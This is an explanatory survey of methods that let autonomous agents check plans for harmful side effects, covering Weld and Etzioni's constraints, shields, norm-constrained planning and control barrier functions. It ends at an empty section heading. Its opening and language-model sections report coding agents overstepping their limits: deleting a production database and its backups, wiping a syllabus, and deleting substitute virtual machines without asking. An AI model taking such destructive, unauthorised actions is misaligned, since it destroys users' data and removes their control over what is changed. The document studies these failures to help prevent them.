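# How autonomous agents can check their plans for physical side effects and harm to others

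## Why reaching the goal is not enough

An autonomous agent, such as a kitchen robot, a car, or a program with access to somebody's files, receives a goal and works out which actions will reach it. Whoever sets the goal describes what should be true at the end, but usually leaves out the much longer list of things that should stay the same. A plan can therefore reach its goal and still ruin a floor or injure a passer-by. Since at least 1994, researchers in planning, robotics and machine learning have looked for ways for agents to check their plans for such effects and reject plans that would cause them.

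*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples of agents that reach their goals but cause harm. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole repairs the road, then leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and a patch of spilt oil on a busy highway. A software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up to tape.

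Agents have since caused the kind of failure described in the second example, from 1994. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. He says that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which were later recovered through Dropbox. These two anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen.

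Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The rule led them to ask how to state the rich, informal notion of harm precisely, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation, what it should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. They proposed two constraints that a planner tests as it builds a plan, which address the first three questions. They only sketched an answer to the fourth, because an agent that steps in to protect people needs to know what they are trying to do, and they suspected that users would find its interventions extremely annoying.

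### A plan, written out

To state any of this precisely one needs a description of plans. The simplest comes from classical planning, the branch of AI in which Weld and Etzioni worked. It represents the world as a set of facts, each either true or false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Take a household robot whose job is to tighten a loose cupboard hinge:

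| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the screwdriver | screwdriver in drawer, hand empty | robot holds screwdriver | screwdriver in drawer, hand empty |
| Tighten the hinge | robot holds screwdriver | hinge tight | nothing |
| Put the screwdriver back | robot holds screwdriver | screwdriver in drawer, hand empty | robot holds screwdriver |

In the initial state, the screwdriver is in the drawer, the robot's hand is empty and the hinge is loose. The goal is the single fact "hinge tight". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. If s is the set of facts true now and a is an action whose preconditions all lie in s, the next state is (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), where Del(a) is the set of facts the action makes false and Add(a) is the set it makes true. Every other fact stays the same. Together, the facts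 and the action descriptions make up the agent's world model, which represents the present state and what each action will change.

The shortest plan here has two steps, taking a screwdriver and tightening the hinge. The goal test checks only whether the hinge is tight, so the plan passes even though it leaves the robot holding the screwdriver.

Classical planning is simple because it assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. None of these assumptions holds in a kitchen with people in it.

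### Changes the goal did not ask for

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. By that definition, the two-step plan has three side effects: the robot now holds the screwdriver, the screwdriver is no longer in the drawer, and the hand is no longer empty. Adding the third action reduces the number to zero. However, the count depends on which facts the designer uses to describe the state. All three side effects come from moving one screwdriver, and a designer who had left out the fact "hand empty" would have counted two.

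A side effect is not bad by definition. Whether this one matters depends on who else wants the screwdriver. Klassen and colleagues also use a screwdriver to make this point. Leaving it in a robot's possession may suit the robot, but it is a loss to every other agent who needs one. Suppose someone in the house plans to assemble a bed that afternoon. That person is a bystander, someone who shares the environment but whom the robot is not serving. The robot has harmed the bystander by limiting what they can do, but an inspection of the objects in the house would not reveal this because the screwdriver is undamaged.

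An action can also change an object without hindering anyone. For example, a robot might scratch the inside of a cupboard that nobody will ever open. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats side effects as a stand-in for what people care about, which is harm to somebody's interests, and says, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The stand-in is practical because an agent can often detect that an object has moved, while finding out what everyone in the building wants is much harder.

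*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) considers only undesired side effects, which it calls "negative side effects", and sorts them by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe them. It also separates side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task from those that don't. Designers find the first kind fairly easily, because the task fails. The second kind can go unnoticed in ordinary testing if the test checks only whether the agent finished the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

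### Why silence amounts to indifference

Classical planning has no place for chance, and it treats a goal as simply met or unmet. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, handles both uncertainty and degrees of success. It has states and actions as before. For each state s and action a it also has transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of each possible next state s′, and a reward R(s, a), a number for how good the step is. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, whatever came earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

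Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the household robot gains 10 points for a tight hinge and loses 1 point for every action except stopping, with γ set to 1. Once the hinge is tight, putting the screwdriver back has a Q-value of −1 and stopping has a Q-value of 0, so the robot keeps the screwdriver. If the tool slips one time in ten, scratching the door and leaving the hinge loose, the Q-value of tightening falls from 9 to about 8.9. It falls only because the robot may have to try again. The scratch doesn't lower it, because the reward does not depend on the paint.

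Amodei and colleagues give the best-known version of this argument. A robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This can happen without any malfunction or hostile intent. The robot's objective gives the vase no weight, so breaking it is worthwhile if that saves even a little time.

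A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but no designer will list every possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues mention short-circuited sockets and damaged walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes small test environments for learning agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and the difficulty is writing down those constraints.

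"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two reasons to address side effects in general instead of task by task. First, knocking over furniture is bad in nearly any task, so a solution for one robot may carry over to another. Second, unplanned changes are more likely to do harm than good, since people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. The second reason holds for an office but is much weaker for a burning building, where the current state needs to change.

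Agents built on language models avoid only some of these problems, even though their training data includes a great deal about vases and backups. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes misbehaviour in coding work partly to the model's tendency to assume that anything the user has not clearly prohibited is allowed, which is the same problem as in the vase example. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of those machines might be gone.

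OpenAI says the absolute rates of such behaviour are low. It tests whether a model leaves a user's edits intact while finishing a job. The largest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.83 on this test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when the job also had to be done correctly. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra takes significantly fewer potentially destructive actions than GPT-5.6. Training evidently helps, but progress from one model to the next has not been steady.

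### Limits that hold over time

A planning goal describes only the final state, but many limits apply to everything that happens on the way. Researchers express these limits in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always not (vase broken)" rules out breaking the vase at any moment, even if the robot later repairs it. "Always (if the robot holds the screwdriver, then eventually the screwdriver is in the drawer)" requires the screwdriver to end up in the drawer after the robot holds it, but sets no deadline. A precise statement like these, in logic or mathematics, is called a specification.

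An observer can tell that an agent has violated the vase specification as soon as the vase breaks. But the screwdriver specification has no deadline, so however long the observer watches, the agent might still return the screwdriver later. A designer who wants to catch that failure in practice has to add a time limit.

Weld and Etzioni considered using a general temporal logic and requiring the agent to prove each action harmless before executing it. They judged this idea elegant but computationally intractable, so they chose a narrower language that a planner could handle.

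### What a check needs, and when it runs

A decision-time check is a test that an agent, or a component attached to it, applies to a plan or action before the agent carries it out. Every check needs a prediction of what the plan will change, a criterion for which changes are unacceptable, and a rule for what to do when the plan fails the check.

An agent can fail to predict a side effect, to recognize it as harmful, or to respond well to it, even when the other two parts work. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and splashes nearby pedestrians. The car's world model may leave out the splash, in which case no criterion for judging harm can help. Or the car may predict the splash but have no information that pedestrians mind. Similarly, they point out that a robot can observe the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone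 objects. Even if the car predicts the splash and counts it as harm, every road to the destination may have puddles. If the car can only refuse, the passenger is left at home. Other rules would have the car slow down or ask. The model that could not find the three virtual machines could also have asked.

The timing of a check decides which failures it can catch. Weld and Etzioni's planner runs its test during planning, before it adds a new action to the unfinished plan. Nothing has happened yet at that stage, so the planner can still look for another way to reach the same subgoal. A check on the finished plan, before the first step, covers the whole sequence. The pothole robot needs this kind of check because its mistake is stopping before the clean-up. Driving a steamroller onto the highway and spreading tar are both proper parts of mending the road, so a check that examined each action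 separately would approve them all, unless it also treated stopping as an action to examine.

Checking again just before each action lets the agent use what it can observe now instead of relying on an earlier forecast. For example, someone may have walked into the room since the robot made its plan. This check is also the last chance to block a single command that deletes a database. The drawback is that the agent may already be partway through its task, and stopping there might not reduce the danger if, for example, a robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

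Researchers fill in these parts in six main ways. The oldest is to name the forbidden effects in a formal language and reject any plan that would cause one. Engineers who build robots and vehicles keep the machine in states from which it can still avoid a collision. Researchers who doubt that anyone can list the harms in advance penalise change in general, reducing the agent's reward according to how much each action alters the world. Others compare what bystanders can do before and after the plan, and prefer plans that leave those abilities intact. Philosophers and computer scientists working on causation ask whether the plan would cause someone to be worse off, and which moral principles would permit it. The most recent approach uses a language model to identify which dangers apply, based on a description of the situation.

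## Forbidding named effects and rejecting plans that cause them

The most direct way to stop an agent from deleting irreplaceable files is to write a rule against it and make the agent's planner reject any plan that would break the rule. People who favour this approach want limits that others can read and audit. Deb, Jeong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Declarative Logic-based Pareto-Optimal Agent Decision Making* that the rules for a self-driving car or a power plant should be in a language that experts in those fields can easily understand.

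Weld and Etzioni also gave a computational reason to prefer constraints to a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world by how good they are. An agent with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan to find it. An agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking any of them.

### Two constraints for a planner

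Weld and Etzioni call their stricter constraint "dont-disturb". Let W₀ be the initial state, Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action, and C a logical sentence such as "file f is read-protected". A plan with n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following holds for every j from 1 to n, and for every way θ of replacing the variables in C with particular objects:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the state on the left. Every instance of C that is true at the start must therefore still be true after each action. The agent does not have to fix instances that were already false. If one of a user's files is readable by everyone when the agent starts work, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any other files readable by everyone.

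Dont-disturb constraints can't contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Even dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(not P) are compatible, and together they forbid any change to P. Ordinary rules, which require a sentence to be true whatever the starting point, can conflict, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of them is consistent.

Dont-disturb overrides the goal. If the agent can free disk space only by destroying valuable files, it should refuse the job, even though an agent that does nothing is not much use.

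The second constraint, "restore", asks the agent to tidy up. It applies only to the final state Wₙ, and it makes an exception where the goal G itself requires C to be false:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The household robot shows why a designer needs both. Dont-disturb(screwdriver in drawer) would stop the robot from ever picking up the screwdriver, so the hinge would stay loose. Restore(screwdriver in drawer) lets the robot take the screwdriver and gives it a reason to add the third action, putting the screwdriver back. The goal takes priority over restore, so the agent carries out a command even if the only way to do so leaves some mess behind.

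### Checking a plan to free disk space

Suppose the agent must bring disk use below 90 per cent, under this constraint:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) or is-a-file(f))

One constraint requires that anything that is now a file either remain a file or have a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has the effect "paper.tex is not a file". Before adding the action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, using a function called "violation". The function returns "false" if the effect can't break the constraint, "true" if it must, and otherwise the condition under which it would. Here it returns "paper.tex is not written to tape".

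Whenever the answer is anything other than "false", the planner must make one of four repairs:

| Repair | What it involves | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accept the action because its effect was already true at the start | Not possible, because the file exists |
| Confront | If the effect occurs only under some condition, add a subgoal that keeps the condition false | Not possible, because deletion is unconditional |
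| Evade | Add a subgoal that makes the violation condition false once the action is done | Possible: copy the file to tape first |
| Refuse | Drop the action and look for another way to reach the subgoal | Possible |

The planner can therefore archive the file and then delete it, or look for something else to delete.

Each call to the violation function is very fast, taking time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of elementary statements in the constraint (written in a standard form). The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to explore, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper, or even forever.

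For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal, then runs the same violation test on the plan's actions and adds a clean-up goal for each mess. If it can't achieve one of these goals, it abandons it and tries the next. Clean-up can itself make a mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests the new actions too. The extra work grows only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals if the agent can easily reverse its actions and can tackle the clean-up goals in any order. Weld and Etzioni conjecture that the order usually doesn't matter.

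The method can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one leaves a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one in the first phase and never reconsider. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, such as searching compressed mail files and compressing them again. Those cases suit the method because many actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

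### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a specification. Weld and Etzioni's planner assumes that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, but a shield's designer also accounts for what the surroundings might do next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield for an agent that is still learning by trial and error.

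The designer starts with a rule in temporal logic whose violation can be detected at a definite moment, like the rule against breaking the vase. A known algorithm turns the rule into a safety automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads what happens one step at a time and enters an error state when the rule is broken. The designer also supplies a second automaton, called an abstraction, which describes roughly how the environment can behave. The abstraction must allow for everything that can really happen, but it doesn't need to include probabilities.

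The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment makes a move that the abstraction allows, and then the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches an error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win however the environment plays. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in that region.

Suppose a robot and a person share a corridor of four cells in a row: a charging bay, then cells 1, 2 and 3. In each round, first the person and then the robot can move one cell or stay put. The person never enters the bay. The rule is "always not (robot and person in the same cell)".

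Write (1, 3) for "robot in cell 1, person in cell 3" at the end of a round. There are twelve such pairs. Three of them are collisions: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The algorithm then removes every pair from which the environment can force a collision. In (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2) the person can simply step into the robot. Next (3, 1) goes, because the person can step to cell 2 and trap the robot at the end of the corridor. Four pairs remain: the robot in the bay with the person anywhere, and (1, 3). They give the shield these instructions:

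| Robot is in | Person has just moved to, or stayed in | Shield allows | Shield blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | Cell 1 or 2 | Stay | Move to cell 1 |
| Bay | Cell 3 | Stay, move to cell 1 | Nothing |
| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Move to the bay | Stay, move to cell 2 |
| Cell 1 | Cell 3 | Stay, move to the bay | Move to cell 2 |

In the last row, the shield blocks the move to cell 2. That move would not cause a collision straight away, but the person could cause one on the next move.

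A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice, passes it on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe action. If the robot in cell 1 chooses to move to cell 2, the shield might make it stay where it is. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. With a post-posed shield the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

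Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rule and block an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. In their example, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in while none flows out, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

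Both guarantees depend on the abstraction. The robot in the corridor never gets past cell 1 because the abstraction allows the person to walk straight into the robot. If the designer assumes that people don't step into an occupied cell, the robot may enter cell 2 while the person is in cell 3. The guarantee then no longer covers someone who might step into an occupied cell, such as a person looking at their phone.

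### Allowing a small probability of harm

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the chance. This often leaves the agent with very few allowed actions, and in some environments no policy is completely safe. Probabilistic shields instead aim to keep the chance of reaching a bad state below a threshold.

An earlier design, the δ-shield, blocks any action that is too much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this does not guarantee any limit on the total risk, because the risks it allows on each action accumulate. In one example, an agent can take a 10 per cent risk three times in a row, for a total risk of 27.1 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

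They also proved that no probabilistic shield of the usual kind can always be safe and still permit every safe policy. Suppose the limit on the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and a disastrous one. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50 per cent, which is within the limit. A policy that chooses it in both has a risk of 100 per cent. When the agent proposes the disastrous action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but allowing it in both rooms would let the total risk reach 100 per cent.

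Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that commit to one option. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a record of choices the agent has made or proposed, and permits each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. An offline shield uses an existing log, while an online shield starts with no data and updates between runs.

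They tested these shields on small simulated tasks, including drone delivery and managing a device's power. The drone task is the largest, with about 87,000 states. The table gives results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20 per cent.

| Shield | Drone: chance of a bad state | Drone: actions allowed | Power: chance of a bad state | Power: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
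| Classical (no avoidable risk) | 0% | 16.0% | 0% | 77.1% |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 13.9% | 91.5% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Online | 19.7% | 73.3% | 6.2% | 87.0% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 74.3% | 9.7% | 90.8% |

The δ-shield worked well on the drone task but had no effect on the power task. The new shields stayed within the limit on both tasks, and on the drone task they were far less restrictive than the classical shield. Even the slowest combination of shield and task handled about 700 decisions a second on one processor core.

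All of these shields need exact transition probabilities, which designers rarely have. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to compute an interval for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence. If a robot has made a certain move 100 times without skidding, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of a skid runs from 0 to about 3.6 per cent. After 20,000 moves without a skid, the upper end falls to about 0.02 per cent. The shield then assumes the worst values within these intervals.

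Their shield also tracks how much risk the agent may still take. If the limit is 10 per cent and two next states are equally likely, the agent could allow 20 per cent in one and none in the other. This avoids the problem of the two rooms because the agent must decide how to divide the risk before the coin toss. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the agent can perform almost as well with the shield as it would under the best safe policy.

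They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, with an overall confidence level of 95 per cent and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields kept to the safety threshold, while shields built from single best estimates often violated it when the number of samples was small or moderate. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the threshold. The measured safety rates come from only 15 evaluation episodes at a time, averaged over three training runs, so the proofs are better evidence than the measurements.

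The proofs also require the designer either to know which transitions are possible or to assume a minimum probability for each, because no number of samples can show that an event never happens.

For agents that can't collect new samples, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar high-probability guarantee for a shield computed from a fixed dataset. Other methods learn to estimate the risk directly. This is more convenient because they don't need a full model of the environment, but it gives less certainty because a learned estimate can be wrong. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurate that estimate is, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a whole multi-step manoeuvre will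 finish safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with shields that check one step at a time, and the agent did its task equally well.

### Choosing among plans under norms

Many agents choose from a library of ready-made plans instead of building new ones. The person who wrote a plan can't foresee every local rule, so researchers have added norms, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions that take effect and lapse as circumstances change.

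In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat norms as constraints on the variables in a plan. Their example is an emergency plan to isolate an area, evacuate it to some area Y and reroute traffic through some area Z. Suppose the emergency is in area 2, and areas 3 and 6 are also unsafe. A prohibition on evacuating people to unsafe places becomes "Y is neither 3 nor 6", and an obligation to reroute traffic nearby becomes "Z is between 3 and 5". Before adopting the plan, the agent attaches these conditions to the steps and checks whether any values satisfy all the conditions in the plan. This prevents it from starting an evacuation and then finding that the next step is forbidden. The computation needed to attach the conditions grows with the number of plans times the number of steps times the number of norms.

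When no plan complies with every norm, Meneguzzi and colleagues let the agent break some and choose the plan with the best balance of benefits and penalties. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated bomb-clearing robot. The robot gained 10 points for blowing up a bomb, lost 100 for doing so too close to itself and lost 1 for entering a square with a dangerous bomb. When dangerous bombs surrounded it, a robot that obeyed every norm never moved. A robot that could weigh norms entered a dangerous bomb's square and blew up the bomb on the opposite side, from two squares away.

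The two robots behaved differently in almost no other situation, so the improvement across random worlds was small. Both took about 13 seconds to choose an action because the program evaluated every possible way of carrying out the plan. In the worst case, this time grows exponentially.

Deb and colleagues keep the rules strict and weigh only the options that satisfy them. In their highway example, the rules first eliminate any set of actions that would, for instance, put two cars in the same place. The car then picks a remaining option that no other beats on one objective without being worse on another. This can also take a lot of computation, since checking whether an option has that property is co-NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

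Whether a norm is written as a ban or as a penalty can change what the agent does. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, gave a simulated warehouse robot the norm of not entering a cell that a person occupies. A ban ruled out those moves, while with a penalty, the robot went around people only when the penalty outweighed the detour.

### Checking again after learning

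A proof about a plan may no longer hold if the agent later changes the plan in response to experience, so designers have to verify the plan again. A shield avoids this problem because it checks actions, however the agent arrived at them.

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) describes how to check plans quickly enough for an agent to do so while it is working. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton. Before deployment, a program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach and either confirms that a property holds or produces a counterexample. The agent runs the check again after each change to its plan. If the new plan fails, the agent uses the counterexample to choose a different change or repair the plan.

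Gordon proved that some kinds of change always preserve certain classes of property, so the agent can make those changes without rechecking its plan. For other changes, Gordon developed algorithms that examine only the part of the plan that the change affects. In tests, one of these algorithms ran up to half a billion times faster than a complete check. Gordon left open how to repair a plan that has failed.

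### Harms missing from the list

The most common objection to this approach is that nobody can list every harm in advance. For example, a shield that only prevents collisions with people will let a robot drive over a toy.

Defenders reply that a short list can cover a lot. The file constraint protects every file on the disk, including ones the designer doesn't know about. Designers can keep adding dont-disturb constraints without making the set contradictory, and they can now use language models to draft temporal-logic rules. A guarantee against a few severe harms may be worth having even if it doesn't cover other harms.

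Applying dont-disturb to every fact in the world model would prevent the agent from doing anything useful, because the constraint overrides the goal. Applying restore to every fact would be more practical, although it gives no protection against damage that the agent can't undo. Some changes are also a legitimate part of the job. Weld and Etzioni point out that making an omelette means breaking eggs, and that the question is how many. They considered a constraint that would minimize the use of valuable resources, but to satisfy it the agent might have to compare every plan, the kind of computation they had hoped to avoid.

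These replies make the list more useful, but the list is still incomplete, so the guarantee covers only effects that someone has named, directly or through a general rule.

### Too many states to check

The other main objection is that the number of joint states grows too fast for a computer to check them all. In Gordon's example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet. Their plans have two, two and three states, which makes 12 joint states. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049 joint states, and each additional agent would triple that number.

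Weld and Etzioni's test partly avoids this problem because it compares effects with constraints instead of listing states, though the planner still has to search for a plan. Shields leave out parts of the environment that don't matter for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the abstraction, not on those parts. The game for the water tank has only 602 states and can be built without knowing how much energy the heater uses. Model checkers can also handle very large systems in favourable cases. Gordon cites one with 10¹²⁰ states, but adds that many of the techniques involved work only for certain kinds of system, and that few are fully automatic.

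Leaving details out makes the computation manageable, but the designer has to be right about which ones matter. The corridor game has only twelve pairs to check, but its guarantee fails if a running child can cover two cells in one turn.

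## Keeping motion within limits from which a collision can still be avoided

The corridor robot moves one cell at a time and can stop at once, but real machines have momentum. A delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second each second needs a metre to stop. If a child is standing half a metre ahead, nothing the robot does from then on will prevent contact.

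Contact injuries depend on positions, speeds and masses, which physics describes far more exactly than anyone has described harm in general. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer and brake machines, therefore base their checks on positions and speeds. They want these checks to run many times a second, because a person can step into a robot's path sooner than a planner can produce a new plan.

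Like a shield, such a check works the same way with any planner. Keeping the two separate is useful because AI components alone can't currently guarantee the failure rate that safety-critical systems need, around one failure per hundred million hours of operation (Sifakis, 2026, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*).

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter changes a planner's proposed command only as much as needed to keep the machine within a set of safe states. It plays the same role for continuous motion as a shield does for a finite list of actions. Engineers usually build safety filters with control barrier functions.

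Let x be the state, for example the positions and speeds of a robot and the things around it. The designer chooses a smooth function h so that h(x) ≥ 0 in the safe states and h(x) < 0 everywhere else. The rate at which h changes, written ḣ, depends on the state and on the command u. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the machine has some command that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

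where α is a positive number that the designer picks. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. A machine that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition never leaves it.

At each control step the filter then solves a small optimisation, given here in the form used in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026):

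choose u to minimise ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

Here u_nom is the planner's command. If it meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does.

Take the delivery robot again. Let d be its distance from the child, v its speed and u its acceleration, with braking as a negative number and b = 2 m/s² as the hardest braking available. The obvious choice, h = d, doesn't work. It would count the robot as safe half a metre from the child at 2 m/s. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) treats the general problem: the designer has to find a smaller set, inside the collision-free states, that the machine is able to stay in. For the robot, that means subtracting the stopping distance:

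h = d − v²/(2b)

If the child stands still, d shrinks at the rate v, which gives ḣ = −v − v·u/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ b · (α·h/v − 1)

Suppose α is 1 per second, the robot is moving at 2 m/s, and the planner outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² because its world model leaves out the child.

| Distance to child | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after filtering |
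|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 | +2 m/s² | +1 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 3 m | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

In the last row the robot brakes fully and stops just as it reaches the child, so a sensible designer would subtract a further margin from h. A larger α lets the robot brake later. With α = 2, for example, it could hold its speed at 2 metres instead of slowing down. Full braking meets the condition whenever h ≥ 0, so the optimisation always has a solution from a safe start.

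This h came from a school physics formula. There is no such formula for an arm with seven joints reaching into a cluttered cupboard, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes deriving barrier functions by hand as generally difficult. A filter can also keep the machine safe but stop it from completing its task, because it corrects only the present command. If the goal lies directly behind a pillar, the filter may cancel the robot's forward motion and leave it standing there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, and cases where the filtered machine circles forever or drifts away without limit.

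### Working backwards from a collision

Backward reachability computes the safe set, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. As in the corridor game, it starts with the collision states and keeps adding states from which no command can avoid the ones already included, until there are none left to add.

For the delivery robot, we can start from a standstill exactly where the child is and work backwards in time, assuming full braking. One second before stopping, the robot was 1 metre away and moving at 2 m/s. Two seconds before stopping, it was 4 metres away and moving at 4 m/s. These points lie on the curve d = v²/4, and if the robot is any closer than that for its speed, it can't avoid a collision. The hand-made function h is zero on the same curve, so in this case it was exactly right.

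The method can also allow for people who move. A robot travelling at 2 m/s takes one second to stop, and a child walking towards it at up to 1 m/s can cover a metre in that time, so the distance the robot needs rises from 1 metre to 2. The child can still walk into the robot after it has stopped, and anyone who writes a rule for shared space has to decide whether to attribute that collision to the robot.

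As with shields, the computation can become too large. Standard methods lay a grid over all the states. With 100 grid points per dimension, the delivery robot's two dimensions require 10,000 points. The seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would require 10²⁸. Engineers therefore simplify the model, compute a smaller safe set, or train a neural network to approximate the answer, which weakens the guarantee.

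### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can avoid computing the largest safe set by giving the machine two controllers. One is capable but unverified, such as a neural network. The other is simple, perhaps "brake in a straight line", and has been proved to keep the machine safe if it starts from any state in a known set. Before the machine carries out a command from the capable controller, a monitor checks whether the command would leave it in that set. If not, the simple controller takes over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software in a running system.

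The proof covers only the monitor and the simple backup controller. The guarantee holds however badly the capable controller performs, although a bad one would trigger the backup so often that the machine got little done. The backup's abilities also limit the size of the safe set. If the backup can brake but not swerve, the monitor will keep a car out of situations where it could avoid a collision only by swerving. The backup also needs a safe state to end in, which is easier to find for a car than for a drone in mid-air.

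### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

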